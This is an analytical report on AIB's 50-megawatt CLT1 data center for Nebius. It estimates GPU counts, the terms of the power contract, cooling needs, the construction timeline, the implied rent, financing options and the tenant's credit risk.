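With 50 megawatts at CLT1, Nebius could run about 14,000 to 23,000 of Nvidia's large AI chips, depending on which generation it installs. It has not named the hardware, but its other commitments make Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform a likely choice. According to Verdict's *Nebius $27bn deal with Meta*, Nebius will supply Meta with $12 billion of dedicated capacity on Vera Rubin, starting in early 2027. Nebius should have been installing these systems for most of a year by the time the first hall at CLT1 is due.

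### From power to chips

Nvidia sells these systems as complete racks. The Vera Rubin NVL72 holds 72 GPUs, the same number as its predecessor, the GB300 NVL72, together with ordinary processors and the switches that connect them all into one machine. Industry estimates put the older rack's power draw at about 140 kilowatts and the newer one's at 190 to 230, depending on how hard the operator runs the chips.

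Some of the 50,000 kilowatts has to go to storage, ordinary servers and the network that links the racks. If these take a tenth, as assumed in the table, 45,000 kilowatts are left for the GPU racks.

| Rack | Kilowatts per rack | Racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | 140 | 321 | about 23,100 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, lower power setting | 190 | 236 | about 17,000 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, higher power setting | 230 | 195 | about 14,000 |

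If storage and networking took a fifth instead, each count would fall by about a ninth. Some people describe the Vera Rubin rack as having 144 chips rather than 72, because they count the two pieces of silicon inside each GPU separately.

Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at roughly three times the speed of the B300, the GPU in the older rack, for the low-precision arithmetic that companies use to run trained models. At that rate, 14,000 Rubin GPUs would do nearly twice as much of this arithmetic as 23,000 B300s on the same electricity.

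The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates that a Nebius building in New Jersey, also with 50 megawatts of IT power, has the computing power of 57,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Meta Aiken* (2026) gives 147,000 H100-equivalents on 129 megawatts for a Meta data center in South Carolina, which it thinks uses B300s. Both estimates come to about 1,140 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A B300 does roughly 2.5 times the work of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so 57,000 H100s equal about 23,000 B300s, the same as in the table. This is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch AI's method also relies on assumptions about how much computing each chip gets from a watt.

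By then, Nvidia could have a newer generation, Rubin Ultra, which its 2025 roadmap scheduled for the second half of 2027 in racks of about 600 kilowatts. The same 45,000 kilowatts would power only 75 of them. A hall designed for 200-kilowatt racks couldn't easily accommodate them, because each would need the power and cooling of three racks in one spot. AIB therefore needs a firm decision from Nebius about its racks well before the building is finished.

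### A year's electricity

Running 50 megawatts of computers at full load for a year would take 438 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about as much as 38,000 homes use.

Actual use will be lower. GPUs draw less power while waiting for data or customers, and operators take some machines out of service for repairs. At an average load of 80 percent, the computers would use about 350 gigawatt-hours a year. But the power connection and the cooling have to handle the full 50 megawatts, because a large training job can keep nearly every chip busy at once.

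### The utility contract

The unnamed utility in AIB's power contract is almost certainly Lockhart Power, a small South Carolina company. The directory entry *BlockchAIn Digital Infrastructure* names Lockhart as the supplier under the site's earlier 40-megawatt contract, and BlockchAIn stated in June that the new contract was with the same utility. AIB's August report seemed to point to Duke, probably because Lockhart buys power from Duke and resells it. This would fit the contract, which mentions that the utility buys wholesale power from a third party.

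The utility delivers power to CLT1 at 34,500 volts, and AIB's own smaller transformers lower it to the voltage the equipment uses. Larger data centers often connect directly to transmission lines at 115,000 volts or more and have to build a substation to bring the voltage down. At CLT1 the utility does that step before the power reaches the site, so AIB doesn't have to order the largest transformers, which are among the slowest items to arrive.

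BlockchAIn said in its May press release that the existing line could carry all 65 megawatts without significant electrical upgrades. The early termination fee offers some support for this. If AIB never takes power or leaves early, it owes the utility only $250,000 for the effect on the utility's infrastructure, which would be very little if the utility were building a new substation for the site. But 65,000 kilovolt-amperes at 34,500 volts is a current of nearly 1,100 amperes, up from about 670 under the old contract, and a typical distribution circuit carries about 600. Either the utility already has several circuits or unusually heavy wires there, or it has to do some work on its own system.

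The same press release described the 65 megawatts as "immediately available", and Quartr's summary of AIB's June share registration listed all 65 as energized. But the contract only requires the utility to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to begin delivery by 15 December 2026.

AIB also has to start taking power within 180 days of the initial delivery date, or the utility may terminate the contract. Counting from 15 December, that period ends on 13 June 2027, months before the first hall is due. The contract sets no minimum amount for this purpose, so AIB could probably meet the condition by powering construction equipment or running some of the old mining machines. The utility would also have little reason to drop a customer that was paying its bills and visibly building. Still, a lender that depends on the power contract would probably want the utility to confirm in writing what counts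 as a start.

The minimum monthly charge began on 1 October 2026, and the half that AIB may defer comes due every 31 December. Minimum charges will total $6 million by the end of 2027. AIB must also provide a deposit equal to two months of its largest expected bill. At AIB's power cost of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, two months at 65 megawatts would come to about $6.6 million. AIB may be able to use a surety bond, an insurer's promise to pay, instead of cash. The contract secures a quantity of power for 15 years, but state regulators can change the price.

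### How much power is left for cooling

Other developers have allowed more than AIB's 1.3 megawatts of utility power for each megawatt of computing. The utility Entergy will provide 330 megawatts to support 245 megawatts of computing at Hut 8's Louisiana campus, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana*. That is a ratio of 1.35. Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.4 for Nebius's New Jersey building. At those ratios, AIB's 65 megawatts would support only 48 or 46 megawatts of computing.

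Whether 1.3 is enough depends mainly on how AIB cools the halls. Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Suppose the computers are using all 50 megawatts on a hot afternoon and chillers, which work like large refrigerators, remove all the heat. If a chiller uses one unit of electricity to remove four units of heat, the chillers need 12.5 megawatts. Losses in transformers and batteries might take another 2.5. That brings the total to 65 megawatts, with nothing left for pumps, fans or lights.

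With liquid cooling, water flows through metal plates fixed to the chips and carries most of the heat outdoors. Nvidia designed Vera Rubin to accept water at up to 45 degrees Celsius, which is hotter than the air in Moore even in a heatwave, so outdoor fans can cool the water without chillers. If the water carries away 85 percent of the heat, and its pumps and fans use 4 watts for every 100 watts of heat they remove, they need 1.7 megawatts. Chillers for the remaining heat need about 1.9 megawatts. With the same 2.5 megawatts of electrical losses, the campus would draw about 56 megawatts, a ratio of 1.12.

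These figures are illustrative, but they are in line with modern liquid-cooled halls, which can average between 1.1 and 1.2 over a year. A campus like this would fit comfortably within the contract. If Nebius asked for colder water or installed a lot of air-cooled equipment, AIB might have to buy more power or deliver less than 50 megawatts on the hottest days.

### How a mining site differs from an AI hall

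AIB started with about 17.6 acres of leased land holding transformers and containerized modules, where mining began in 2022, according to Data Center Map's *AIB South Carolina CLT1*. Forty megawatts would have powered around 12,000 mining machines at about 3.3 kilowatts each. The table compares a typical containerized mining site with a typical AI hall.

| Part | Bitcoin-mining site | AI hall |
|---|---|---|
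| Cooling | Fans blow outside air through the machines | Liquid cools the chips, and air cools the rest |
| Backup power | Usually none | Batteries, then diesel generators |
| Redundancy | Little; a fault stops some machines | Spare cooling and power units, often two power routes |
| Density | Machines of 3 to 4 kilowatts on shelves | Racks of 140 kilowatts or more |
| Floor loading | Light machines in containers on the ground | Racks of about 1.4 tonnes or more on a strong floor |
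| Fiber links | An ordinary internet connection can be enough | Several high-capacity lines on separate routes |
| Outages | The owner loses income until power returns | Customers' work stops, and the operator may owe credits |

Many of these differences arise because mining tolerates interruptions better than AI training does. A mining machine makes vast numbers of independent guesses, so one that loses power for an hour loses only an hour's income. AIB could shut its whole site in June and restart it for two weeks in September with little technical difficulty. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs work on one model and exchange results every few seconds. If some fail, the whole job usually stops and restarts from its last saved copy, and the customer loses the work done since then.

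Even a voltage dip lasting a fraction of a second can cause this kind of failure. Under the utility contract, such dips are part of normal service, and customers must protect their own sensitive equipment. At CLT1, this means batteries that take over instantly and supply power until generators start. Backing up the whole campus would take around 20 diesel generators of 3 megawatts each, plus spares. Some AI companies accept less backup for training because they can restart a job from a saved copy, but Nebius sells to customers who expect the service to stay up. The contract also lets the utility ask AIB to run its backup generators during tests or grid restoration, so both sides seem to have expected AIB to install some.

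AI computing can also cause trouble for the grid. Miners draw power at a nearly constant rate, but GPUs in a training run often calculate in unison and then pause together to exchange results, so their demand can swing by many megawatts within seconds. The utility may restrict or cut off service if AIB's equipment disturbs other customers' voltage. Such disturbances are a bigger concern on a small utility's distribution system than on a large transmission line. AIB or Nebius can smooth the swings with batteries or energy storage inside the racks, and Nvidia has built some storage into its recent power supplies.

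WhiteFiber's campus in North Carolina gives an idea of the standard that AI cloud companies expect. Converge Digest reports that WhiteFiber designed it as "Tier 3-equivalent", which means that technicians can service any piece of equipment without shutting down the computers. Its cooling is "N+1", which means that WhiteFiber installs one more cooling unit than the hall needs. Each cabinet can draw up to 150 kilowatts, which is enough for a GB300 rack but too little for a Vera Rubin rack even at its lower power setting, although the campus was not due to start billing until April 2026. AIB will have to provide more power per cabinet than WhiteFiber does if Nebius brings Vera Rubin racks.

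### What AIB can reuse

The power connection is the most valuable thing AIB keeps, and other companies buy mining sites to get one. According to TechRadar's *Cracks in the crypto world*, the data center developer AiOnX took a 77 percent stake in the mining company Genesis Digital Assets in a $500 million deal that gave it access to 1.3 gigawatts of power. That comes to about $385 per kilowatt, or $500 if the price covered only 77 percent of the power. AIB paid $550 per kilowatt for its smaller plot in Texas. These prices are a small fraction of the cost of building an AI hall.

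AIB can also reuse the access road, some of the buried cable and, if its ground lease allows the new buildings, the land. It may be able to reuse the existing transformers, which already take 34,500 volts, but it would have to check that their output voltage, condition and position suit the new halls. Some might at least power construction work or the cooling equipment.

Nearly everything else has to be new. The old containers are cheap boxes with fans, with no pipes for liquid, no room for heavy racks and no second source of power. AIB needs a building with strong floors, a cooling plant, batteries, generators, switchgear (the switches and circuit breakers that control the power), fire protection and security.

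The site also needs much better network links. Thousands of optical cables will connect the racks inside the halls, and at least two separate fiber routes should connect the halls to the wider internet. AIB's chief executive also runs TigerDC, and the nearest phase of TigerDC's campus is less than a mile away, according to Data Center Map. A second large customer nearby could give a telecoms company more reason to lay fiber to the area, but the two campuses may also compete for the same electricians.

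### Building the halls

AIB has published only an outline of the design. In May BlockchAIn announced "a new AI-optimized data center shell", which it expected to complete in about nine months, by late February 2027. It put Christopher Iannacone, a former director of project management at Amazon, in charge. At the time it planned for only about half the present capacity.

AIB also calls its approach modular. In data center construction, this usually means that a factory assembles and tests sections such as a power room or a set of cooling pumps, and trucks deliver them nearly complete. Builders can pour the foundations while the factory builds these sections, and fewer electricians have to work on site. The May plan for a new shell suggests that AIB will put up a fairly conventional building and use factory-made sections for the power and cooling, but it could also assemble the halls from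 modules.

Before construction starts, AIB and Nebius have to agree on how much power each rack will draw, how warm the cooling water can be and how much backup Nebius wants. AIB can then finish the drawings, apply for permits and order equipment. It has to order the equipment with the longest delivery times first, often before the drawings are complete, because a missing generator can delay a building that is otherwise ready.

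Waiting times vary with the supplier and the size of the order. In the mid-2020s, buyers commonly waited two years or more for the largest power transformers, which CLT1 doesn't seem to need. Large diesel generators and medium-voltage switchgear often took one to two years, while smaller transformers and chillers could take about six months to a year. If AIB had ordered generators on the day the companies announced the agreement and waited 15 months, they would arrive at the very end of 2027. AIB could shorten the wait by taking over another buyer's place in the queue, buying equipment a dealer has in stock or renting generators for the first few months.

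Keel, another former miner, faced the same problem and hired PowerSecure to provide backup power at its planned AI campus in Moses Lake, according to The Energy Mag's *Keel Taps PowerSecure for Backup Power at Moses Lake Data Center*. By August 2026, Keel had received its first modules from the manufacturer Vertiv, along with other equipment with long delivery times. It expected the campus to be ready in 2027 at the earliest.

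While the equipment is on order, contractors can remove the containers, level the ground, bury pipes and cables and pour foundations that can bear the racks. They then put up the frame, walls and roof. Next they install the transformers, switchgear, batteries and generators, and connect the outdoor cooling units to the pumps inside. The fit-out that Nebius is paying for comes last.

AIB then has to show that the hall works before any computers go in. Technicians test each machine separately, then run the whole hall with load banks, large electric heaters that stand in for 25 megawatts of computers. They cut the utility supply to see whether the batteries and generators take over, and switch off pumps to check that the spare ones start. They also flush the cooling pipes, because dirt left by welding can block the narrow channels in the plates that cool the chips. These tests take weeks, and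 a serious fault can mean waiting for a replacement part.

A project in Texas suggests how quickly a company can do all this. Giga Energy began building a 60-megawatt AI data center there in July 2026 and aims to finish it in less than eight months, as Bacudo (2026) reports in *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease*. That is under half the time of a traditional project, which would therefore take at least 16 months. AIB has 11 to 14 months from the board's approval in November 2026 to finish its first hall in the last quarter of 2027, which is slower than Giga's plan but faster than usual. Giga hadn't finished its building when it announced the schedule. It also makes some of its own electrical equipment, so it may wait less for suppliers than AIB will.

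After AIB hands over a hall, Nebius still has to bring in its racks, connect them to the cooling and the network, and test them together. This can take weeks or months for about 100 Vera Rubin racks, roughly half of what the campus could hold. If rent starts at handover, Nebius will pay for the hall before its customers can use the chips. It can shorten that period by having the racks ready to deliver, but they will lose value in a warehouse if the hall is late.

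## Can the rent pay for the building?

Rent can probably pay for CLT1, but only if Nebius stays beyond its first 12 years or another tenant takes its place. AIB expects to spend about $800 million on the site, and its estimates imply an average net rent of roughly $88 million a year. Over 12 years, that would cover construction but not all the interest. AIB also has to raise nearly all of the $800 million before it collects any rent.

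### What Nebius probably pays

AIB hasn't disclosed the rent or the total value of the contract. It came closest on 22 October, when its managers told investors to expect a "yield on cost" of at least 11 percent, according to Quartr. Yield on cost is a building's yearly income, usually after running costs, divided by what it cost to develop. On a development cost of $800 million, that would be at least $88 million a year.

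The managers used the average rent over the whole term, so the first year would bring in less. Under AIB's August outline, the rent would rise each year by 3 percent or by consumer price inflation. At 3 percent, each dollar of first-year rent adds up to $14.19 over 12 years. An average of $88 million a year comes to about $1.06 billion over the term, so the rent would be about $74 million in the first year and $103 million in the last. Nebius would pay $124 a month per kilowatt of IT capacity at first and $147 on average.

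An earlier AIB Data Centers slide, from August, leads to almost the same starting figure. It assumes that each megawatt would earn about $1.5 million a year before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, or $75 million for 50 megawatts. AIB then applied this rate to its whole 570-megawatt pipeline to get about $872 million a year. That total looks about 30 percent too high, because AIB seems to have worked out the rate per megawatt of computing and then applied it to megawatts of grid power. The slide gives earnings of $31.2 million for a typical site, which at this rate implies about 20 megawatts. That matches the IT capacity in AIB's draft lease from the spring rather than the 26 megawatts of utility power behind it.

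The estimate for CLT1 falls in the middle of a wide range set by other landlords' leases. The largest is Hut 8's lease of a Texas data center to an unnamed company, worth at least $9.8 billion over 15 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). Value the Markets' *Hut 8's Share Surge Following Strategic Data Center Lease Announcement* gives its size as 352 megawatts of IT capacity. The cheapest is a lease between the Bitcoin miner Ionic Digital and Nscale, worth about $2 billion over ten years. Davis Polk's *Ionic Digital $2 billion lease agreement for hyperscale data center with Nscale* says it covers the site's full 234 megawatts.

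| Lease | Megawatts | Years | Value | Average per kilowatt per month | Same rate for 50 MW over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhiteFiber and Nscale | 40, IT | 10 | $865 million | $180 | $1.3 billion |
| AIB's March letter of intent | 20, IT | 10 | $400 million | $167 | $1.2 billion |
| Hut 8, Texas | 352, IT | 15 | $9.8 billion | $155 | $1.1 billion |
| CLT1, implied by AIB's yield | 50, IT | 12 | $1.06 billion | $147 | $1.06 billion |
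| Giga Energy, Texas | 60, type unclear | 10 | $1 billion | $139 | $1.0 billion |
| Ionic Digital and Nscale | 234, probably total power | 10 | $2 billion | $71 | $0.5 billion |

The rents differ partly because the companies count megawatts differently. If Giga's 60 megawatts are total power and the site has the same 1.3 ratio as CLT1, its computers get 46 megawatts and the rent is about $181 per kilowatt, as high as WhiteFiber's. The same adjustment raises Ionic's rent to only $93. Lease length also matters because a longer lease includes more yearly increases. Value the Markets reports that Hut 8's rent also rises 3 percent a year, which puts its first-year rent at about $125 per kilowatt, almost the same as the estimate for CLT1.

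Nscale almost certainly pays for its own electricity on top of Ionic's rent. At AIB's price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one kilowatt for a month costs about $51, which would leave Ionic only $20 of its $71 rent for the building. Since electricity can't explain why the rent is so low, Ionic is probably providing less than AIB is, perhaps a site with power and a simple building that Nscale will finish itself. That makes Ionic's rent a poor guide to CLT1, and the $0.5 billion it suggests is probably far too low.

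Headline values can also include money that a tenant hasn't committed to pay. Hut 8's lease would be worth $25.1 billion if the tenant used all its renewals. Digi Power X (2026), another small developer, values its Columbiana contract at up to $1.07 billion over ten years, but the first phase accounts for only about $402 million of that. By the same method, AIB could value the Nebius agreement at about $2.3 billion over 22 years, though readers could fairly ignore more than half of that.

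### The $6.56 billion illustration

EconoTimes reports that an October presentation by AIB valued contracts for four other sites at $6.56 billion over 12 years, with rent rising 3 percent a year. None of the four sites had a customer as of 14 October, and AIB said the figure was neither a forecast nor a target. It still shows what rent AIB thinks it can charge.

First-year rent is about $462 million ($6.56 billion divided by 14.19). AIB's pipeline on 22 October was 345 megawatts, or 280 without CLT1. Quartr's *AIB Data Centers (AIB) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) also mentions a 280-megawatt expansion pipeline in a conference headline, so the four sites together probably total 280 megawatts. If all of that were IT capacity, the rent would be $138 per kilowatt per month. But AIB normally gives its pipeline in utility power. If the ratio of utility power to IT power were 1.3, IT capacity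 would be about 215 megawatts and the rent would be $179 per kilowatt per month.

If $179 already includes the extra 10 to 20 percent that AIB's managers expect from their next leases, Nebius pays between $149 and $163 in the first year, or $89 million to $98 million for the whole campus. This is $15 million to $23 million more than the yield on cost implied. AIB may have to spend the difference on staff, maintenance and other running costs that the tenant doesn't cover, or its illustration may have been optimistic. Lenders can count only on what is left after such costs, so the $74 million implied by the yield on cost is the better first-year figure for judging how much AIB can borrow.

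### What the building costs

AIB's $800 million budget is $16 million per megawatt of IT capacity, or $12.3 million per megawatt of utility power. Outside estimates suggest this is realistic.

The property firm JLL expects developers worldwide to add about 100 gigawatts of data center capacity between 2026 and 2030, creating $1.2 trillion of real estate value (*2026 Global Data Center Outlook*, 2026). That is $12 million per megawatt, which would make CLT1 worth $600 million if JLL counts IT capacity and $780 million if it counts total power. The value of a finished building normally includes the developer's profit, so construction should cost somewhat less. JLL's average also covers data centers that don't need dense racks or liquid cooling.

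Mega Or, another of Nebius's landlords, offers a closer comparison. The Israeli developer is building two facilities for Nebius and expects to spend $880 million, or $11 million per installed megawatt, according to CTech. At that rate, CLT1 would cost between $550 million and $715 million.

Columbia Business School gives a higher figure. It puts the total cost of a 200-megawatt AI data center at $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment. The other $2.6 billion is for the building and its power supply, which comes to $13 million per megawatt of total power. The school multiplies the 200 megawatts by 70 percent before pricing the equipment. If this means that 140 megawatts reach the computers, the building and its power supply cost $18.6 million per megawatt of IT capacity. At that rate, CLT1 would cost about $930 million.

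AIB's budget is in the upper half of this range, so the company doesn't appear to be understating the cost. But AIB has little room for error, because a 10 percent overrun would add $80 million, more than three times the $25.5 million in cash and restricted cash it had on 30 September.

That cash would cover about 3 percent of the budget. AIB had $52.8 million at the end of June, so it used more than half its cash in one quarter. The Texas purchase took about $11 million, and the quarter's loss accounted for roughly $5 million. Some of the remaining $11 million in spending probably went on deposits for CLT1's equipment, since Quartr reports that AIB has placed its main orders and invested some equity in the project. AIB may not be free to spend all its remaining cash, because banks often require a small company to set money aside to back letters of credit, such as those worth $7.75 million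 for the Texas site.

AIB can't easily raise the rest by selling shares. In August its 76 million outstanding shares traded at $1.30 each, which valued the company at about $99 million, one-eighth of the cost of CLT1. To raise $100 million at that price, AIB would have had to sell about 77 million new shares, and existing shareholders would then have owned less than half of the company.

### Where the money would come from

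The table gives the amounts that AIB's managers described in October.

| Source | Planned amount | Cost to AIB | Place in the queue for repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project debt | $500–600 million | Interest in the high single digits | First |
| Deposit and prepaid rent from Nebius | Not given | Less rent or a refund later | Usually behind the project lender |
| Preferred equity | $100–150 million | Return in the low teens, plus a possible share of the gains | After all debts |
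| Common equity | The rest, $50–200 million | A share of whatever is left | Last |

The order of repayment matters most if the project fails. Suppose AIB spends $800 million, Nebius leaves, and a buyer pays $500 million for the halls. A lender owed $550 million would take all of it and lose $50 million, and the preferred investors and AIB would get nothing. If the buyer paid $650 million, the lender would recover everything and $100 million would remain for the others. Lenders accept the lowest return because the preferred investors and AIB lose money first.

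Nebius has already put its fit-out charge and security deposit in escrow, and AIB has received a first draw. AIB will spend most of the fit-out charge on preparing the halls for the racks. The deposit protects AIB if Nebius stops paying, and AIB normally has to return it at the end of the lease. These payments therefore cover little of the building's cost, but they help AIB get cash early. It expects cash from the project within two or three months of starting, long before either hall opens.

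Prepaid rent could contribute more. AIB expects customer prepayments to cover "a meaningful share" of CLT1's initial development costs, and the 12 months' rent in its August outline would be $74 million to $98 million. But prepaid rent is money AIB would otherwise collect later. If it covers the first 12 months after the halls open, AIB will have a large loan to repay in a year when its tenant owes no rent. The lender might require AIB to spread the credit over many years or hold back a reserve. Nebius could also recover the money if it terminated the agreement under the conditions described earlier.

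The preferred equity is expensive. Quartr reports a return in the low teens, which AIB would probably pay "in kind" during construction, adding it to what it owes instead of paying cash. If investors put in $125 million at 13 percent and construction took 15 months, AIB would owe them about $146 million when the halls opened. The investors might also receive 10 to 20 percent of the project's gains. AIB accepts these terms because the alternative is to sell common shares at a low price, and its managers told investors they don't plan to do that to complete CLT1.

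Even if AIB raised the most it hopes for, $600 million of debt and $150 million of preferred equity, it would need another $50 million. That is about twice the cash it had at the end of September. However, money already spent on the project may count towards the $50 million.

AIB had not obtained the financing when it reported its third-quarter results on 16 November. In October its managers aimed to have it within two months, by about 22 December. Northland Capital Markets, an investment bank, is advising AIB on the project financing, including the debt and preferred equity, and Bank Street Group is AIB's capital adviser. Such firms prepare the figures, approach investors and help negotiate terms. EconoTimes doesn't report that either has promised any money of its own. The "feedback" that lenders might fund 70 to 80 percent of the cost is encouraging, but it doesn't oblige anyone to lend.

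### How large a loan the rent supports

A project lender won't let repayments take all of the income, because one late payment or costly repair could then cause a default. With a coverage ratio of 1.3, the project has to earn $1.30 for every dollar it owes the lender that year. The maximum loan is then:

debt = yearly net rent ÷ (coverage ratio × yearly payment per dollar borrowed)

Suppose the net rent is $60 million a year, the coverage ratio is 1.3, and AIB repays the loan in equal yearly amounts over 12 years at 9 percent interest. Each dollar borrowed then requires payments of just under 14 cents a year, which at a coverage ratio of 1.3 takes about 18.2 cents of net rent. Dividing $60 million by 18.2 cents gives a loan of about $330 million.

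AIB's own figures allow a larger loan. The next table uses 8.5 percent as a reasonable reading of "high single digits" and keeps the assumed coverage ratio of 1.3. The last column shows how much more AIB would need to reach $800 million after raising $150 million of preferred equity and spending all of its cash, about $25 million.

| Net rent used | Interest and repayment period | Loan | Still missing |
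|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 9%, 12 years | $330 million | $295 million |
| $74 million, first year | 8.5%, 12 years | $420 million | $205 million |
| $88 million, average | 8.5%, 12 years | $500 million | $125 million |
| $74 million, first year | 8.5%, 20 years | $540 million | $85 million |

The third row is generous, because a lender also wants to be safe in the early years, when the rent is below average. It could ask for repayments that rise with the rent, which would allow a loan of about $480 million.

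Only the last row is well within AIB's target of $500 million to $600 million. In that row, the lender sets repayments as if the loan ran for 20 years but requires the remaining balance when the initial lease ends. AIB would still owe about $320 million around 2040, just as Nebius decided whether to stay. AIB would have to find a new lender willing to rely on a renewed lease or a new tenant. Repaying a $550 million loan in full over 12 years would cost about $75 million a year, slightly more than the first year's net rent.

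Applied Digital, a larger developer that also leases to AI cloud companies, aims to keep its debt at five to six times its yearly net operating income, according to AllMind AI. At CLT1, that ratio would allow a loan of between $370 million and $450 million based on the first year's rent, or up to about $530 million based on the average yearly rent. AIB aims to borrow roughly seven to eight times the first year's rent.

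A year's prepaid rent would nearly close the gap in the last row, if the lender allowed AIB to spend it on construction. In the second row, AIB would still need about $130 million. AIB can also ask for more preferred equity, bring in a partner to own part of the site, or delay the second hall until the first is earning rent, though that delay would conflict with its promise to Nebius.

The financing also has to pay off for the investors as a group. If the halls were worthless after 12 years, the rent would return the $800 million plus about 4.3 percent a year, around half the rate AIB expects to pay its lender. To earn 8.5 percent overall, investors would need the halls to be worth about $460 million then. One five-year renewal, with rent still rising 3 percent a year, would provide nearly all of that. The project can therefore work without Nebius staying for 22 years, as long as the buildings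 remain useful for about 17.

AIB's managers suggested a much higher value, saying that finished sites could sell for 15 to 20 times their yearly net income. On first-year rent, that would make CLT1 worth between $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. It is hard to see why a buyer would pay that with Nebius as the only tenant. Rent over the initial term totals only 14.2 times the first year's rent, so a buyer who paid 15 times would not get its money back before the first renewal. A price that high would make more sense for a building leased for longer to one of the world's richest companies.

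### How lenders see Nebius

Lenders to CLT1 need to know whether the tenant will still be paying in year 12. Microsoft and Google have large profits from other businesses and some of the highest credit ratings of any company. If demand for AI computing fell, either could keep paying rent on an empty hall for years. Nebius depends on that demand for most of its income, so it would probably have trouble paying rent just when AIB had trouble finding another tenant.

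Nebius can easily afford the rent today. The first-year rent of $74 million is about 3 percent of its annualized revenue from the second quarter of 2026. Its customers have committed to spend more than $40 billion, and it expects over $9 billion in prepayments this year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nebius Group reports 454% revenue growth in Q2 2026*.

The Energy Mag also reports that Nebius's operations brought in $2.25 billion of cash that quarter, even though the company made a loss. This is weaker evidence that Nebius can pay rent than it seems. About $1.2 billion came from an increase in deferred revenue, which is money customers have paid for services they haven't yet received, and another $1.19 billion came from a fall in the amount customers owed. Without those two items, operating cash flow would have been slightly negative. Nebius still has to provide the computing its customers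 have paid for, and it can't count on a similar inflow every quarter.

Lenders have also considered whether Nebius's customers can pay. When Nebius borrowed $775 million in July, it backed the loan with GPUs already in use and, according to Data Centre Review's *Nebius upsizes debt raise to $5bn as its AI infrastructure spending accelerates*, the income from a contract with an investment-grade customer, meaning one that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Nebius hasn't said who will use CLT1, so AIB's lenders may have no such customer to rely on.

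Hut 8's Texas lease shows what a stronger tenant can offer. Its chief executive told Reuters that a "high-investment-grade" company had committed for 15 years on a "take-or-pay, triple-net basis with no termination for convenience". Under take-or-pay terms, the tenant owes rent whether or not it uses the space. Triple-net means it also pays property tax, insurance and maintenance. The ban on termination for convenience means it can't leave just because its plans have changed. AIB's lease is three years shorter, and its August outline was only "modified net", so AIB may have to pay some of those costs itself. But the estimated first-year rent is about the same, which suggests that AIB isn't being paid much extra for taking a riskier tenant.

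The difference affects how much a landlord can borrow. Applied Digital sold $2.15 billion of notes at 6.75 percent to fund one of its campuses. If CLT1 could borrow at that rate and had a 15-year lease, its first-year net rent of $74 million would support a loan of about $530 million, compared with $420 million at 8.5 percent over 12 years. Fleet Data Centers borrowed $3.8 billion to fund part of a fully leased Nevada site with 200 megawatts of critical IT capacity, according to Milbank (2026). That is $19 million per megawatt, more than AIB's entire budget per megawatt.

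A lease with an AI cloud company can still earn a good credit rating. AllMind AI reports that the Applied Digital company that leases to CoreWeave, Nebius's closest competitor, received an A3 rating, well within investment grade, after the two sides amended their leases. AllMind AI doesn't describe the changes, but they must have given lenders more protection than CoreWeave's promise alone. AIB could seek something similar through a guarantee from Nebius's parent company, a larger deposit or a bank letter of credit. CTech reports that a Nebius subsidiary signed the lease with Mega Or, so AIB may have to ask for the parent guarantee specifically.

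Nebius's equipment also gives lenders some protection. At Columbia Business School's estimate of $40 million of equipment per megawatt, Nebius would install about $2 billion of hardware at CLT1. It would lose a lot of income if it left that hardware idle to avoid paying less than $100 million a year in rent. This protection begins only once Nebius has installed the chips, and it will weaken as they age.

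AIB is seeking its loan amid concern about AI borrowing. CoreWeave's bonds fell sharply in October and triggered a sell-off in AI infrastructure shares, according to Reuters' *Nebius gets $3.5 billion Citi facility for data center growth* (2026). In November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". If lenders charged AIB 9.5 percent interest instead of 8.5, the first-year rent would support about $20 million less debt over 12 years, nearly as much as all the cash AIB had in September.

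## Why does Nebius rent from AIB, and how much does the site matter to it?

Nebius rents from AIB because customers want more computing than its powered buildings can run. CLT1 accounts for less than 2 percent of the power Nebius has contracted for, so the company could lose the site without serious harm. But at the prices Nebius charged in 2026, a full campus would bring in $1 billion or more a year, at least ten times the estimated rent.

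### What Nebius has promised its customers

Microsoft and Meta have placed by far the largest orders.

| Customer | Signed | Value | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2025 | $17.4–19.4 billion | New Jersey, with later phases now due in the first half of 2027 |
| Meta | 2025 | About $3 billion over five years | From 2026 |
| Meta | 2026 | Up to $27 billion over five years | $12 billion of dedicated capacity, from early 2027 |
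| Reflection | July 2026 | More than $1 billion | Access to Nvidia's newest chips |

Converge Digest (2025) gives the range for Microsoft and the 2026 start for the smaller Meta contract, which Nebius (2025) valued at about $3 billion. The "up to" in the larger Meta contract refers to $15 billion beyond the dedicated capacity.

That $15 billion probably explains why totals for Nebius's order book differ. In June, S&P Global counted more than $45 billion of long-term agreements, which must include most of the $15 billion. Nebius reported $38.7 billion of revenue yet to be earned under signed contracts as of 30 September, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность* (2026).

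The $38.7 billion was only $1.2 billion more than three months earlier, even though Nebius had signed over $12 billion of contracts since the start of July. Nebius earned about $1 billion during the quarter, so new contracts can have added only a little over $2 billion by the end of September. Most of the $12 billion therefore either was signed in October and November or doesn't yet count toward the total.

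Nebius could have sold more if it had had more capacity. In November 2025 its founder and chief executive, Arkady Volozh, said that the company had "sold out all available capacity", as Converge Digest reported. In August 2026 he described four new contracts worth more than $1 billion each on average, at $20 million to $25 million per megawatt. Nebius also told investors that it could already sell all its planned 2027 capacity on those terms, as 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)Q2电话会* (2026) reported.

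Nebius has an interest in describing demand this way, but its customers' prepayments support the claim. Prepayments covered 50 to 60 percent of the capital spending needed for new contracts in the second quarter, and more than 100 percent in the third quarter for contracts that met Nebius's criteria. Customers would be unlikely to pay for the equipment in advance if they could easily rent the same thing elsewhere.

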